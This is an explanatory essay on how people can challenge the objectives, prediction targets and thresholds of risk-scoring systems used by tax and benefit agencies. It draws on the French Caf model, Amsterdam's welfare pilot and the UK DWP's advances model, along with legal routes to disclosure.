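# Contesting the optimisation objectives of AI systems that supervise firms or citizens

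## What a supervisory system optimises

Tax offices, benefit agencies and inspectorates have far more cases than inspectors, so they have to choose whom to check. Many now use a supervisory system to help them choose, which is software that a public body or its contractor uses to monitor firms or citizens and to decide whom to check, sanction or assist. Such a system typically gives each firm or person a risk score, which staff use to rank the cases.

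The score serves an optimisation objective, which is the quantity the builders want the system to maximise or minimise. This might be the money recovered per audit or the number of wrong payments found. Two agencies with the same law, data and staff will visit different households if one ranks cases by how likely an error is and the other by how large it would be. Contestation by affected people, firms or their representatives can therefore seek to change the objective itself, as well as a rule or a single decision. This is difficult because a minister, an auditor and a data scientist may each mean something different by the "objective" of the same system.

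### Where the software enters

Supervision is a cycle of three stages. Someone sets a standard, for example that claimants must report their income every quarter. Someone gathers information about whether people meet it. Then someone acts to change behaviour, with a fine, a repayment demand or a letter of advice. Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Regulation*, call these parts "directors", "detectors" and "effectors", and Yeung (2018), in *Algorithmic regulation*, classifies automated systems by how they handle each stage. Algorithmic regulation means steering behaviour by continuously collecting data, comparing it with a set goal and adjusting rules or interventions accordingly.

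An AI system usually enters at the information stage. In 2023, Amsterdam piloted a model that scored welfare applications. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register at overheid.nl, the model only advised whether an application needed more investigation; one employee checked that advice, another investigated and a third decided. The software did not write the welfare rules or refuse anyone, but it still affected the other stages. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how an investigator could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. Being selected is therefore a burden even for people who did nothing wrong. The results of checks also go into the agency's records, which it may later use to judge the system, retrain it or rewrite a rule. When a system's choices shape the data used for such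 decisions, the cycle is a feedback loop.

### Five things called "the objective"

The broadest of the five is the statutory purpose, which is what the agency is meant to achieve under the law. France's family benefit offices, the Caf, pay 13.8 million households a month. Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026), a note on the model that helps the offices choose whom to check, gives their purpose as paying the "juste droit", meaning the right amount at the right time, as legislation defines both. Underpayments and overpayments both breach that purpose.

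Ministries, auditors and parliaments cannot observe a purpose, so they judge the agency by a performance indicator. One French indicator is the estimated value of errors that remain 24 months after payment. Ray and Dessigny (2026), in *Les indus et erreurs de la Caisse nationale des allocations familiales*, a report by two members of the National Assembly, put it at 6.8 billion euros for 2024, or 8.5% of the sums paid. A record of the Assembly's finance committee splits this into 5.4 billion overpaid and 1.4 billion underpaid. The indicator is fairly close to the purpose, but because it is measured in euros, one large error outweighs many small ones that may hurt poor households more. The local offices also have financial targets, which are further from the purpose. Ray and Dessigny found that more professional anti-fraud work had raised the yield of checks but reduced their coverage, and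 they want targets for the number of checks as well.

The next choice is the prediction target, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Cnaf, the national fund that heads the Caf network, chose an overpayment of at least 600 euros in total, lasting at least six months. The target no longer includes underpayments. The Caf defend this by saying that overpayments predominate and that only 10% of underpayments remain uncorrected after two years, against 60% of overpayments; the six-month minimum spares people whose overpayment would have resolved itself. These are serious reasons if the aim is to reduce total error with few staff. They fit less well with an April 2026 press file in which the Caf list finding underpayments among the algorithm's uses. Inspectors do find underpayments once they open a file, but being underpaid does not move a person's file up the model's ranking.

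A statistician asked for the objective may point to the loss function instead. This is the formula that measures, during training, how far the predictions lie from the recorded outcomes, and training adjusts the model to make the total small. Cnaf uses logistic regression, a simple model that weighs facts about a file and turns the sum into a probability. Statisticians normally fit it by minimising the log loss. For a file with outcome *y* (1 if it meets the target, 0 if not) and predicted probability *p*, this is

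−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)],

averaged over all files. If the overpayment exists, a prediction of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 costs about 2.30.

The outcome *y* equals 1 for an overpayment of 600 euros and for one of 12,000, so a model with an excellent loss may not distinguish large overpayments from small ones. The loss is also averaged over every file, whereas the agency acts only on the few ranked highest. *Aequitas* (2018), which presents a toolkit for auditing models for bias, therefore treats precision among the top *k* cases, the share of them that are true finds, as the measure of interest in such settings. Builders can also change the loss without changing the target. Amsterdam did so after a test in which its model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city gave some groups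 of training cases more weight and others less, which almost eliminated the difference, but Lighthouse Reports found new biases in the live pilot, mostly in the opposite direction.

The last layer is the threshold, together with the number of checks the agency can carry out. A threshold is a cut-off above which a case counts, either in a score or in the definition of a target, as with Cnaf's 600 euros. Amsterdam sent applications scoring above 0.56 to investigators. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that setting such a cut-off is an ethical decision, because it fixes how much wrongful suspicion the agency accepts. Suppose a case has probability *p* of being worth investigating, a needless investigation does harm *a*, and a missed case does harm *b*. Investigating is worth it when *pb* exceeds (1 − *p*)*a*,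 which means that *p* exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the scores are true probabilities, a cut-off of 0.56 therefore treats a needless investigation as about 1.3 times as bad as a missed case. Amsterdam's scores probably were not true probabilities, because more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while staff had flagged only about 7% of the people on benefit.

Cnaf's system has no fixed cut-off for the score. Inspectors receive a list in descending order and work from the top, so their capacity determines how far down they get. In 2024 the Caf carried out 166,000 checks from this list. Random checks had shown that 18% of files met the target, which would be roughly 2.5 million households, so the checks from the list equalled perhaps one-fifteenth of that number. The Caf point out that more checks mean going further down the list, which spreads the effects beyond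 the groups with the highest scores. A budget decision can therefore change who is checked without any change to the model. Inspectors also depart from the list, partly to plan their travel. According to minutes of an ethics working group that the Caf published, 37% of files scoring 0.9 or more under the previous model went unchecked for twelve months.

### Two checks, four files

Suppose a benefit office can check two out of four files and its forecasts are perfectly sound. File A has a 90% chance of a 300-euro overpayment, B a 40% chance of a 2,000-euro overpayment, and C a 10% chance of a 12,000-euro overpayment. D has a 70% chance of a 1,500-euro underpayment. The expected error for each file is the chance multiplied by the amount.

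| File | Chance of overpayment | Expected overpayment | Expected error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | €270 | €270 |
| B | 40% | €800 | €800 |
| C | 10% | €1,200 | €1,200 |
| D | 0% | €0 | €1,050 |

Ranking by the chance of overpayment picks A and B, ranking by expected overpayment picks B and C, and ranking by expected error in either direction picks C and D.

Each pair of files does well on one measure and poorly on another. Checking A and B finds 1.3 overpayments on average, but only 1,070 euros. Checking B and C recovers 2,000 euros on average, but both checks find nothing 54% of the time if the files are independent. Checking C and D corrects 2,250 euros of error, the most of any pair, but 1,050 euros of that goes to a claimant, and the net gain to the public purse is 150 euros. A manager with a recovery target would call that a failure, while someone who takes "the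 right amount" literally would call it the best result available.

If the office instead uses a target like Cnaf's, the chance of an overpayment of at least 600 euros, and all the overpayments ran long enough to count, the system drops A and selects B and C, the same files as under expected overpayment. If a budget cut then leaves money for only one check, the 600-euro target selects B, while expected overpayment selects C. If the office can instead afford three checks, ranking by the chance of any overpayment and ranking by expected overpayment both select A, B and C, and D is still not checked. Any objective that counts only overpayments will rank D below every other file with any risk of overpayment, however accurate the forecasts become.

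### Proxies and missing outcomes

The example assumed that the office knew the quantity it cared about. Usually an office has a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) describes models that predict whether someone will report a child again or whether the child will enter foster care within two years, because nobody can observe the risk of future maltreatment. The authorities decide whether a child enters foster care, so a model that predicts this is partly predicting what the authorities will do.

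*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 study of American health care by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, made the choice of prediction target a recognised source of bias. It examined a commercial system that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. The predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But at the same level of illness, Black patients cost about 1,800 dollars a year less because they received less care, so an accurate forecast of cost understated their need. When the researchers trained otherwise similar models on different targets, the Black share of the highest-risk group ranged from 14.1% for total cost to 26.7% for active chronic conditions. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* now includes a check on whether the target is an appropriate proxy. Proof that a model predicts its target well therefore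 does not answer a challenger's complaint that the target is wrong.

Even a well-chosen target has a recorded value only for some cases. An agency learns whether a file contained an error only when it checks the file. This is the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome a model learns from. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail, where a court discovers whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists financial auditing, child welfare and policing among the fields where researchers have encountered the problem. Rotterdam's retired welfare model was also exposed to it because, as overheid.nl's *Reexamining benefit recipients* records, the model predicted unlawful benefits from data on people the city had investigated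 in earlier years.

If the office in the example checks files like A and B for ten years, it will learn a great deal about them and nothing about files like D. A model retrained on those results will have the same gap. The gap also hinders anyone who proposes a different objective. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls a project on small loans in which he could test a stricter system against real repayments but not a more generous one, because there was no repayment data for loans the lender had not made. In supervision, a proposed objective can't be tested on cases that it would select for checking but that the agency did not check.

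Random audits, which check randomly drawn cases, show how common errors are in the whole population. The Caf check 6,000 random files a year, and Cnaf built its 2026 model on 12,000 of them. Cnaf also froze the model for several years instead of updating it from new checks, which prevents one kind of feedback loop. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, put the US tax agency's random audits at about 15,000 returns a year. The drawback of random audits is that they check many people who made no error.

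Random audits measure common errors well but rare ones poorly. In a simple random sample of 12,000 files, an estimated share of 18% has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, but an error that affects one household in 2,000 will appear about six times, too few to show much about who makes it. Random audits also don't correct a poorly chosen target. The French audits record underpayments as well as overpayments, so Cnaf had the data for a target that counts both and decided against it.

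### Written and learned objectives

Cnaf's target is a written objective. It fits in one sentence, and anyone who reads it can object to the 600 euros or to the missing underpayments. A learned objective is one that a system acquires in training and that no document states in full. Even a model with millions of parameters can have a one-line written objective. Amsterdam's model falls between the two types. The city wrote down the target, "investigation worthy", but the meaning of those words depended on past judgements by its staff, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Andrews and colleagues warned in 2017 that the way such algorithms learn may not be transparent even to the people who set them up. Someone who challenges a learned objective must first infer it from the system's decisions, because there is no full written statement to dispute.

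## Why critics dispute the objective and not only the decisions

A household that an agency checks without good reason can complain, but even a successful complaint does not change what the system looks for. Several lawyers, political theorists and computer scientists have argued that the choice of what to look for is the one to dispute. Some of them were responding to a short essay in which Tim O'Reilly, an American technology publisher, proposed that governments should regulate by feedback.

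### O'Reilly's four steps

*Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, O'Reilly's chapter in Code for America's *Beyond Transparency* (2013), begins with examples of continuous regulation, such as mail providers that filter out spam and car electronics that adjust the mix of fuel and air. According to O'Reilly, they all share four elements: "a deep understanding of the desired outcome", real-time measurement of whether it is occurring, algorithms that adjust as new data arrive, and a periodic, deeper analysis of whether the algorithms are correct and perform as expected.

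He wanted government to work the same way. Laws would specify goals, rights and limits in broad terms, and officials would keep revising the detailed regulations, as programmers revise code, until the regulations achieved the goals. One of his examples was the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which had begun to use models to flag hedge funds whose results were much better than those of funds with the same stated method. The commission then investigated each case at length, whereas Google quickly changes its rules for everyone when it finds a new kind of spam.

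None of the four steps reviews the outcome itself. This is easiest to see in the language of control theory, the engineering of self-correcting systems such as thermostats, which Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019), in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, apply to O'Reilly's proposal. A controller observes the state of something, compares it with a target state and acts on the difference. In its simplest form,

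*u* = *K*(*r* − *y*),

where *y* is the observed state, *r* the target, *u* the action and *K* the rule that turns the gap into an action. O'Reilly's measurement step supplies *y*, his adjustment step produces *u*, and his periodic analysis asks whether *K* is a good rule. The target *r* comes from outside the loop. If a benefit office sets *r* at zero overpayments and measures only overpayments, the loop can run perfectly for years without registering a single household that received too little.

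O'Reilly thought goals were open to criticism, but he left them to legislation. His scheme can correct a bad proxy for a goal. He notes that speed limits are meant to make roads safe rather than to slow cars, so a limit that varied with traffic and weather might serve that goal better than a fixed one. He also wanted governments to measure results against the "original, clearly-specified goal" of a regulatory system as well as its current rules. A challenger could use that principle against an agency whose target had drifted from its statute.

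Statutes seldom specify goals in the detail that software needs. Cnaf, the French family benefit fund, itself chose to target overpayments of at least 600 euros. O'Reilly's list of risks covers secrecy, the loss of privacy and the reuse of data for new purposes, but not the choice of a wrong outcome. He describes competition as the safeguard for Google, since a search engine that favours advertisers may lose its users to Bing. Competition does not protect benefit claimants, who cannot take their files to a rival office.

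### Goals that people do not share

O'Reilly's best example of regulation with clear outcomes is central banking. He writes that interest groups may want the US Federal Reserve to move at a different time, but most accept the need for what it does. Yet he describes the bank as managing interest rates, inflation and the overall state of the economy. When improving one of these makes another worse, the bank needs to know how much each matters, and people who agree on the list may disagree about that. In February 2014 Tim McCormick asked O'Reilly on Twitter whether "wicked problems" rule out a deep understanding of the desired outcome, because the values behind them conflict. The term, from a 1973 essay, refers to problems on which people cannot agree what would count as a solution. A later book by O'Reilly asks for a "clear" understanding of the outcome where his earlier essay asked for a deep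 one, but this change does not answer McCormick's question.

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, had argued in MIT Technology Review that laws, markets and technologies would not hold back the demand for data, and that politics would have to. His *The rise of data and the death of politics* (2014) applies that argument to O'Reilly's idea of algorithmic regulation. Data-Pop Alliance's *Technocratic Bias Risks Eroding the Legitimacy and Efficacy of the Data Revolution* describes the article as an in-depth assessment of what such regulation would mean for democracy. A feedback loop can start only after somebody has set the desired outcome, and people in a democracy disagree about outcomes as well as means. A government that hands a problem to such a loop therefore treats one side's goal as settled, and afterwards discusses only how well the loop performs.

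One of Morozov's examples was the *redditometro*, an Italian tool that compared what people spent with the income they declared. It could catch ordinary taxpayers who lived beyond their declared means, but he thought it was ineffective against rich families with offshore arrangements. He proposed asking whom such a system works for, as well as whether it works. That is a good question because the system's purpose sounds uncontroversial. As an account of Morozov's views at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) puts it, "Who doesn't want to stop terrorism, stamp out tax evasion". People who agree on that purpose can still disagree about whose evasion the tax office should look for first.

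People clearly do disagree about outcomes, even where benefit errors are concerned. The claim that a feedback loop ends the discussion is weaker, because measurements can support a political argument if the agency publishes them. Ray and Dessigny, the two members of the National Assembly, used French statistics on errors and checks to object that checks had become more lucrative while reaching fewer people.

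Morozov also objected that governments that rely on such loops manage effects and neglect causes. An office that judges itself by the overpayments it finds per check would look worse if it simplified its forms, because claimants would make fewer mistakes and inspectors would find less. No improvement to the rule *K* would reveal this problem.

### A goal fixed in advance

Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, turned O'Reilly's slogan into a concept for analysis. Under Yeung's definition, a system collects data and refines its operations "to attain a pre-specified goal". This goal also separates regulation from looser forms of coordination. *Algorithmic governance* makes the same distinction, treating regulation as intentional and directed at a goal, whereas governance can include coordination that nobody intended. If a system counts as regulation in Yeung's sense, then somebody chose its goal, and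 a challenger can ask who chose it and whether the law allowed them to. In the United States, the answer to the second question depends partly on delegation.

Yeung sorts these systems by three two-way choices, which gives eight types. The standard of behaviour is either fixed or adaptive. Monitoring either relies on historic data or makes predictions from inferred data. The system then either acts automatically or makes a recommendation to a person. A camera system that fines every driver who exceeds a fixed speed limit is fixed, historic and automatic, but would become adaptive if the limit changed with the traffic. The French and Amsterdam models combine fixed benefit rules with prediction and recommendation.

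The classification helps show where safeguards belong. An automatic fine calls for a quick appeal, while an official can still stop a bad recommendation. But the classification does not sort systems by their objectives. If the French offices began to rank files by expected error in either direction, inspectors would visit different households, yet the system would stay in the same one of the eight categories. Legislators who attach duties to the type of system, such as stricter rules for automatic sanctions, would therefore not regulate the objective.

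Ulbricht and Yeung (2021) reviewed studies that used the concept. They found it valuable, mainly because it draws attention to the many value-laden choices people make when building such a system, but they conceded that goals are often less clear than Yeung's definition implies. They cite Bellanova and de Goede's work on two security programmes, one built on airline passenger records and the other on international bank transfer data. The aim of "securing" was uncertain and changed as the programmes developed. Officers gave extra scrutiny to people the software had flagged, who found it unwelcome and frightening, although nobody had designed it as a punishment.

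When the official goal is vague, a challenger can still dispute the lower layers, which then matter more. Software cannot rank people by "security" or "lawfulness", so someone has to supply a quantity, and the vaguer the official aim, the more that person decides. Amsterdam's "investigation worthy" label is an example. Ulbricht and Yeung also argue for looking beyond single cases, because rights that people assert one by one may fail to protect collective interests from the cumulative effect of a system used on everybody.

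### Where the power to choose goes

Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, approaches the matter from the rule of law. Regulation in the broad sense is any deliberate steering of behaviour, but in *Law as Information in the Era of Data-Driven Agency* (2016) she argues that law should also preserve people's part in making it and their ability to contest its legal effect. In her slides for a 2019 talk, COHUBICOL's *From Text-Driven Law to Automated Regulation*, she argues that the principle of legality requires front-line officials to have some power to decide and to remain accountable for how they use it, and that algorithmic decision-making shifts this power to the system's developer. A court or complaints body that questions only the official may therefore be questioning the wrong person.

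Hildebrandt's remedy, in *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* (2018), is "agonistic machine learning". Developers, lawyers and the people subject to the decisions would have a duty to challenge the software adversarially during its design, instead of waiting for its results. She was writing about legal software that predicts outcomes and extracts arguments, so extending her argument to tax and benefit systems needs some care. Amsterdam's officials kept their power over the final decision, but the designers gained the power to choose which applicants the investigators would see, and her argument applies fully to that choice. *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* (Smuha, 2024) extends this kind of analysis to EU law, examining how public bodies' reliance on algorithmic regulation can damage each of six principles of the rule of law.

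Cristianini and Scantamburlo, who come from computer science, reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They use the term "social machine" for an arrangement in which people and technical devices together perform a task that neither could easily manage alone, such as a bureaucracy or eBay. Each participant does a small part and need not know what the whole is for. They argue that once software hands out rewards and penalties according to a score, control shifts to the reward function, and so to whoever sets the rule for calculating that score.

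Their argument depends on people adapting to the score. They cite university rankings, which began as public information about performance. Universities responded by hiring "ranking managers" and manipulating internal rules to improve their positions, and so came to pursue a proxy for its own sake. But universities know what the rankings reward, whereas taxpayers and claimants often don't know what raises their risk scores and so can hardly adapt to them. The agency's own staff do know their targets. The French offices, which have financial targets, therefore resemble the universities more closely than the households they inspect do. A challenger who suspects that a reward function is distorting behaviour should look at the inspectorate as well as the public.

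The same paper recommends the management theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does". This is sound advice about evidence, since designers' intentions are a poor guide to effects. But if the maxim is taken literally, the French model's purpose is whatever the model brings about, and a challenger could not complain that it falls short of the purpose of paying the right amount. Cristianini and Scantamburlo also warn that the match between proxy and goal may deteriorate as society changes, and ask, without answering, who will then be in charge of changing the value function.

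### Facts, accepted risk and norm

Many complaints about a supervisory system have nothing to do with its objective. The framework in Freiesleben and colleagues makes it possible to tell which ones do. Let *y* be 1 if a person really has the property that the agency cares about, and 0 if not. Given the true facts *x* about the person, *y* equals 1 with some probability *p*(*x*), and a decision is warranted if this exceeds a threshold *τ*. The agency knows neither *p* nor, always, *x*. It has recorded facts *x′* and a model's estimate *q*, and it acts when

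*q*(*x′*) > *τ*.

A challenger can attack this at three places.

| Challenge | What is in dispute | Example from a benefit check | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the facts | The record *x′* or the estimate *q* | The file shows a job that the claimant has left | Corrected records, conflicting models, facts the model ignored |
| To the accepted risk of error | The threshold *τ* | A cut-off of 0.56 exposes too many honest applicants to investigation | The number of needless checks and the harm they do |
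| To the norm | The property *y* | The office looks for overpayments and ignores underpayments | The agency's stated purpose, results under another target |

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately confine themselves to the facts, and their discussion of conflicting models shows the limits of a factual challenge. Developers could usually have used the same data and method to produce many about equally accurate models that differ only through choices such as a random starting value. Suppose 70 out of 100 such models would flag a household and 30 would not. If the records are correct and the agency's model is effectively a random draw from the hundred, there is at least a 30% chance that its decision departs from what the facts warrant, which is a serious ground for complaint. But all hundred models learned to predict the same *y*. If every one of them flagged the household, the claimant would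 have lost the argument about the estimate but could still argue that the agency was looking for the wrong thing.

Explanations have the same limit. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change in the facts that would have reversed the decision. LIME, another common method, estimates which facts pushed the score up or down for cases close to this one. Anchors identify a set of facts that nearly always suffices for the result. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when an explanation conflicts with a correct human intuition, it shows only that the model errs somewhere in the neighbourhood of the case, which is not enough to overturn the decision. Explanations help even less with a challenge to the norm, because all these methods vary the facts and record how the model's output changes while the target *y* stays the same. A claimant who learns that her irregular income raised her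 score knows why the model predicted a large overpayment, but not why the office searches for large overpayments. A notice could state the target, but the statement would be identical for everyone and would describe the system, not her case.

Individual decisions also give the wrong people the chance to object. The household that loses most when the target leaves out underpayments is one that nobody visits, so it has no decision to appeal and no explanation to request. A household with a genuine overpayment of 700 euros is visited but has no factual complaint, because the system found what it was designed to find. Where inspectors work down a ranked list with fixed capacity, a claimant who gets her selection cancelled frees a place for the next file, and the office carries out as many checks as before, selected in the same way.

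Some challenges to the norm are harder than others. Freiesleben and colleagues hold decision-makers to their own principles, partly because most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court. This tactic also works for objectives. Someone who points out that the French offices exist to pay the right amount, but that their target counts only overpayments, is holding them to their own purpose. Cnaf replies that most underpayments correct themselves, but the two sides at least share a premise and disagree about matters that data can inform. Someone who believes the state should never reclaim money overpaid to poor families through honest mistakes has to change the purpose itself, which will probably require the legislature.

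### Doubts about prediction itself

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan take the criticism furthest. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) they object to a whole category of systems, those that use machine learning to predict a person's future and decide about the person on that basis. Developers defend such systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and her co-authors reply that the systems tend to fail by those very standards, for seven recurring reasons:

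- A good prediction need not lead to a good decision.
- The measurable target differs from what people care about.
- The training data differ from the population on which the agency uses the model.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
- Technical adjustments do not cure unequal performance between groups.
- The people affected have little opportunity to contest the result.
- People change their behaviour in response to the system.

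"Against Predictive Optimization" examines eight systems in consequential fields such as criminal justice and child welfare and finds the same flaws repeatedly. It therefore concludes that whoever wants to deploy such a system should bear the burden of proof.

Supervisory systems only partly fit the category. When a French inspector opens a file, any overpayment already exists, so the model is estimating a present fact and the unpredictability of people's futures matters less. Random audits, where an agency has them, also reduce the mismatch between the training data and the population. A model that forecasts whether a child will enter foster care has neither advantage, so the case against prediction is much stronger there.

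Two of the seven objections carry over fully. The first is that the target differs from what matters, as in the French omission of underpayments. The second is that a prediction does not settle what to do. Even if a model correctly predicts that a family has been overpaid, a home visit may not be the right response, since a letter might have been enough. An agency can't answer either objection by making the model more accurate. It could answer them by giving up the model, but it would still have to choose whom to check, and officials would make that choice again unless the agency drew cases at random.

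### What a written objective makes possible

The best reply to the critics starts by comparing algorithms with human officials. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue that human decisions are often harder to inspect than software. An official who discriminates can offer a respectable reason afterwards, and may even believe it. The builders of an algorithm have to specify an outcome, select training data and decide which facts the model may use. If the law makes them record these choices, outsiders can examine the records and rerun the model with altered inputs to see what changes. The algorithm also puts numbers on trade-offs between values that an official may never have put into words.

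Because Cnaf put the French threshold of 600 euros in writing, a claimants' group can ask for 300 or 1,000 instead. An inspector who habitually ignores small overpayments also applies a threshold, but no one can look it up. Cristianini and Scantamburlo describe a less sympathetic case, the Chinese county of Suining, which gave each citizen 1,000 points. It deducted 50 for a drunk-driving conviction and 35 for having a child without family planning permission, then sorted people into classes from A to D, with better access to jobs at the top and more scrutiny at the bottom. The classes disappeared after criticism in the state media. It is hard to imagine local officials retreating so quickly if they had favoured and punished the same people informally.

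Hildebrandt argues in her slides that discretion is governed by norms, since officials act within the law and have to account for what they do. They can also adapt to circumstances that no designer foresaw. Reuben Binns, whose work Ulbricht and Yeung discuss, distinguishes justice as consistency, which a machine may deliver, from justice to the individual, which a machine cannot secure by itself and which simply adding a human to the process does not secure either. These are good reasons to keep discretion in the final decision, but they are less persuasive for the selection of cases. An inspector who picks several hundred files a year may be able to defend each choice without ever having said what she looks for, and someone who disputes an objective needs to see the pattern across those choices.

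Still, the reply holds only if the written part extends to the target and the threshold. "Pay the right amount" is in writing, but a challenger can learn almost nothing from it about who will be checked. Amsterdam wrote down its target as well, but officials' earlier discretionary decisions determined what the words meant, so their unexamined habits carried over into the model. *The 'rule of law' implications of data-driven decision-making* (2018) describes this as a general shift in public administration from norms that people consciously design to norms derived from data. It is harder to say whether the critics' arguments still work when the whole objective is learned.

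The written objective must also be the one that determines the checks. French inspectors do not follow their ranked list strictly, so a challenger who read only the model's documentation would miss part of what determines who is visited.

Secrecy can defeat the reply. O'Reilly accepted that search engines and card companies hide their methods to prevent gaming, and tax offices say much the same. Cristianini and Scantamburlo see a dilemma, because full publication invites gaming and anything less makes it harder for people to work out how best to act. The dilemma is milder for the objective than for the model's details. A claimant who knows about the 600-euro threshold could try to keep an overpayment just below it, but would not learn which facts raise a score. An agency with good reasons to hide the model's weights may therefore have much weaker reasons to hide the objective.

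Finally, Kleinberg and his co-authors wrote about discrimination, where a statute already sets the norm and a court can order an organisation to disclose its records. A claimant who only thinks that 600 euros is the wrong figure has a weaker basis for invoking such a norm or obtaining the records.

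## Finding out what the system optimises

Someone who thinks a benefit office is looking for the wrong thing must first find out what it looks for. Asking for seven separate items works better than asking for "the algorithm", because different people in the office know different layers of the objective.

An official description can fall far short of the seven items, as an example from the British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) shows. DWP pays Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and lends new claimants an advance on their first payment. Since May 2022 it has used a model to select requests for advances that staff should examine before paying. The last column below compares the seven items with *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's entry for the model in the government's public register of algorithms.

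| Ask for | What it reveals | DWP's register entry |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of the prediction target | Which errors count, and in which direction | "Probability of UC Advance being fraudulent", learned from past outcomes |
| The thresholds, in the target and in the score | How small an error counts, and how much needless suspicion the agency accepts | "High risk", with no cut-off |
| The source of the training cases | Whether the model learned from random checks or from earlier suspicions | DWP withholds it |
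| The number of checks | How far down the ranking staff go | DWP withholds it |
| The performance indicators | What managers count as success | About three times as effective as random selection |
| The costs counted | Whether anyone weighed the harm to honest people and the price of the system | A median delay of one extra day for flagged requests that staff approve |
| The options rejected | What else the agency thought feasible, and why it refused | None; other controls are "complementary" |

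The most important item is the definition of the target, and a word like "fraud" is not enough to define it. Somebody coded each past request as a 1 or a 0, and a challenger needs the rule they used. If DWP coded a request as fraudulent whenever staff refused it, the model predicts refusals. DWP has also described the target in different ways. It told one member of the public that the model flags requests with a high risk of "incorrectness", which would include honest mistakes.

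Ratios can hide as much as vague definitions. If staff would refuse 2% of randomly chosen requests, a model three times as effective finds 6%, and 94 out of every 100 flagged applicants wait for nothing. If they would refuse 20%, only 40 do. DWP's "three times" fits both cases, so a challenger should ask for the counts behind it. In a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, DWP did give some: staff had refused about 7,000 flagged requests in three years, which directly saved less than £5 million. Whether that is a net gain depends on what the model cost to build and run, the question behind Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

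Challengers can easily overlook the targets an agency considered and rejected, but knowing about them can make a case much easier to argue. An agency that once considered another target can hardly call it impossible, and the challenger can dispute the agency's reasons for rejecting it.

### Requests and registers

A register is the easiest place to start. The Dutch register showed which employees handled an Amsterdam application after the model had scored it. The British register entry for DWP's advances model appeared in December 2025, more than three years after the model went live. DWP left out much of the technical detail under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement. The empty fields are still useful to a requester because they show what information DWP presumably holds but has chosen not to publish.

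The next step is a freedom-of-information request. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) examines 51 requests about DWP's fraud and error systems that people had made through a public website since 2018. DWP answered seven in full and 24 in part. In the early years, people who asked for a named document did better than those who asked how the department used data. From 2020 DWP relied on section 31 much more often to withhold information, and in four cases it released documents only after the requester complained to the Information Commissioner, who oversees the Freedom of Information Act. Other people who asked for the same documents but did not complain did not receive them.

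A request can usefully name the data protection impact assessment, the equality analysis, the business case and the minutes of the meeting that approved the model. These documents can be useful even when heavily redacted. One redacted impact assessment, which DWP released after a complaint, showed that the department had trained a model on a million live cases before payment, which partly covers the third item on the list.

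Broad requests can also exceed the cost limit. Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner* reports a 2026 case about the algorithm that sets the order in which DWP moves people from older benefits to Universal Credit. The tribunal found that DWP held more information than it had disclosed, but that answering the request would cost more than the law requires an authority to spend. A narrower request, such as "the rule used to label training cases, in the version in force on 1 October", is safer than "all documents about the model".

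### Source code and personal data

Spain's Supreme Court went further on 11 September 2025, ordering the government to release the source code of BOSCO, the government software that checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, had asked for the code because it believed BOSCO was turning away people who were entitled to the discount. Two lower courts had refused the request. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that intellectual property and security justified complete secrecy.

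The ruling obliges the authority to reveal the program, which in BOSCO's case contains the eligibility rules as the software applies them. It would help less with a trained model, because the code may show how the agency cleaned its data and fitted the weights, but the weights and past cases are in other files. A challenger should therefore ask for the script that creates the outcome column in the training data, since it contains the executable definition of the target. An inspectorate would also have a defence that did not fit BOSCO, because Spain's transparency law allows limits on access that would harm inspection and supervision. Some agencies publish code without a court order, as the French Caf did for its model.

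A person can also ask for the data an agency holds about them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to an automated decision is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment was unfavourable. The court held that she could demand an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

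A public authority that takes automated decisions has the same duty to tell a claimant which of her data it used and how they affected the result. The court suggested that the authority could do this by showing how different data would have changed the outcome. Like other explanations of single decisions, this may not reveal what the system optimises, although a claimant can reasonably argue that the "principles" of a risk score include what the score predicts.

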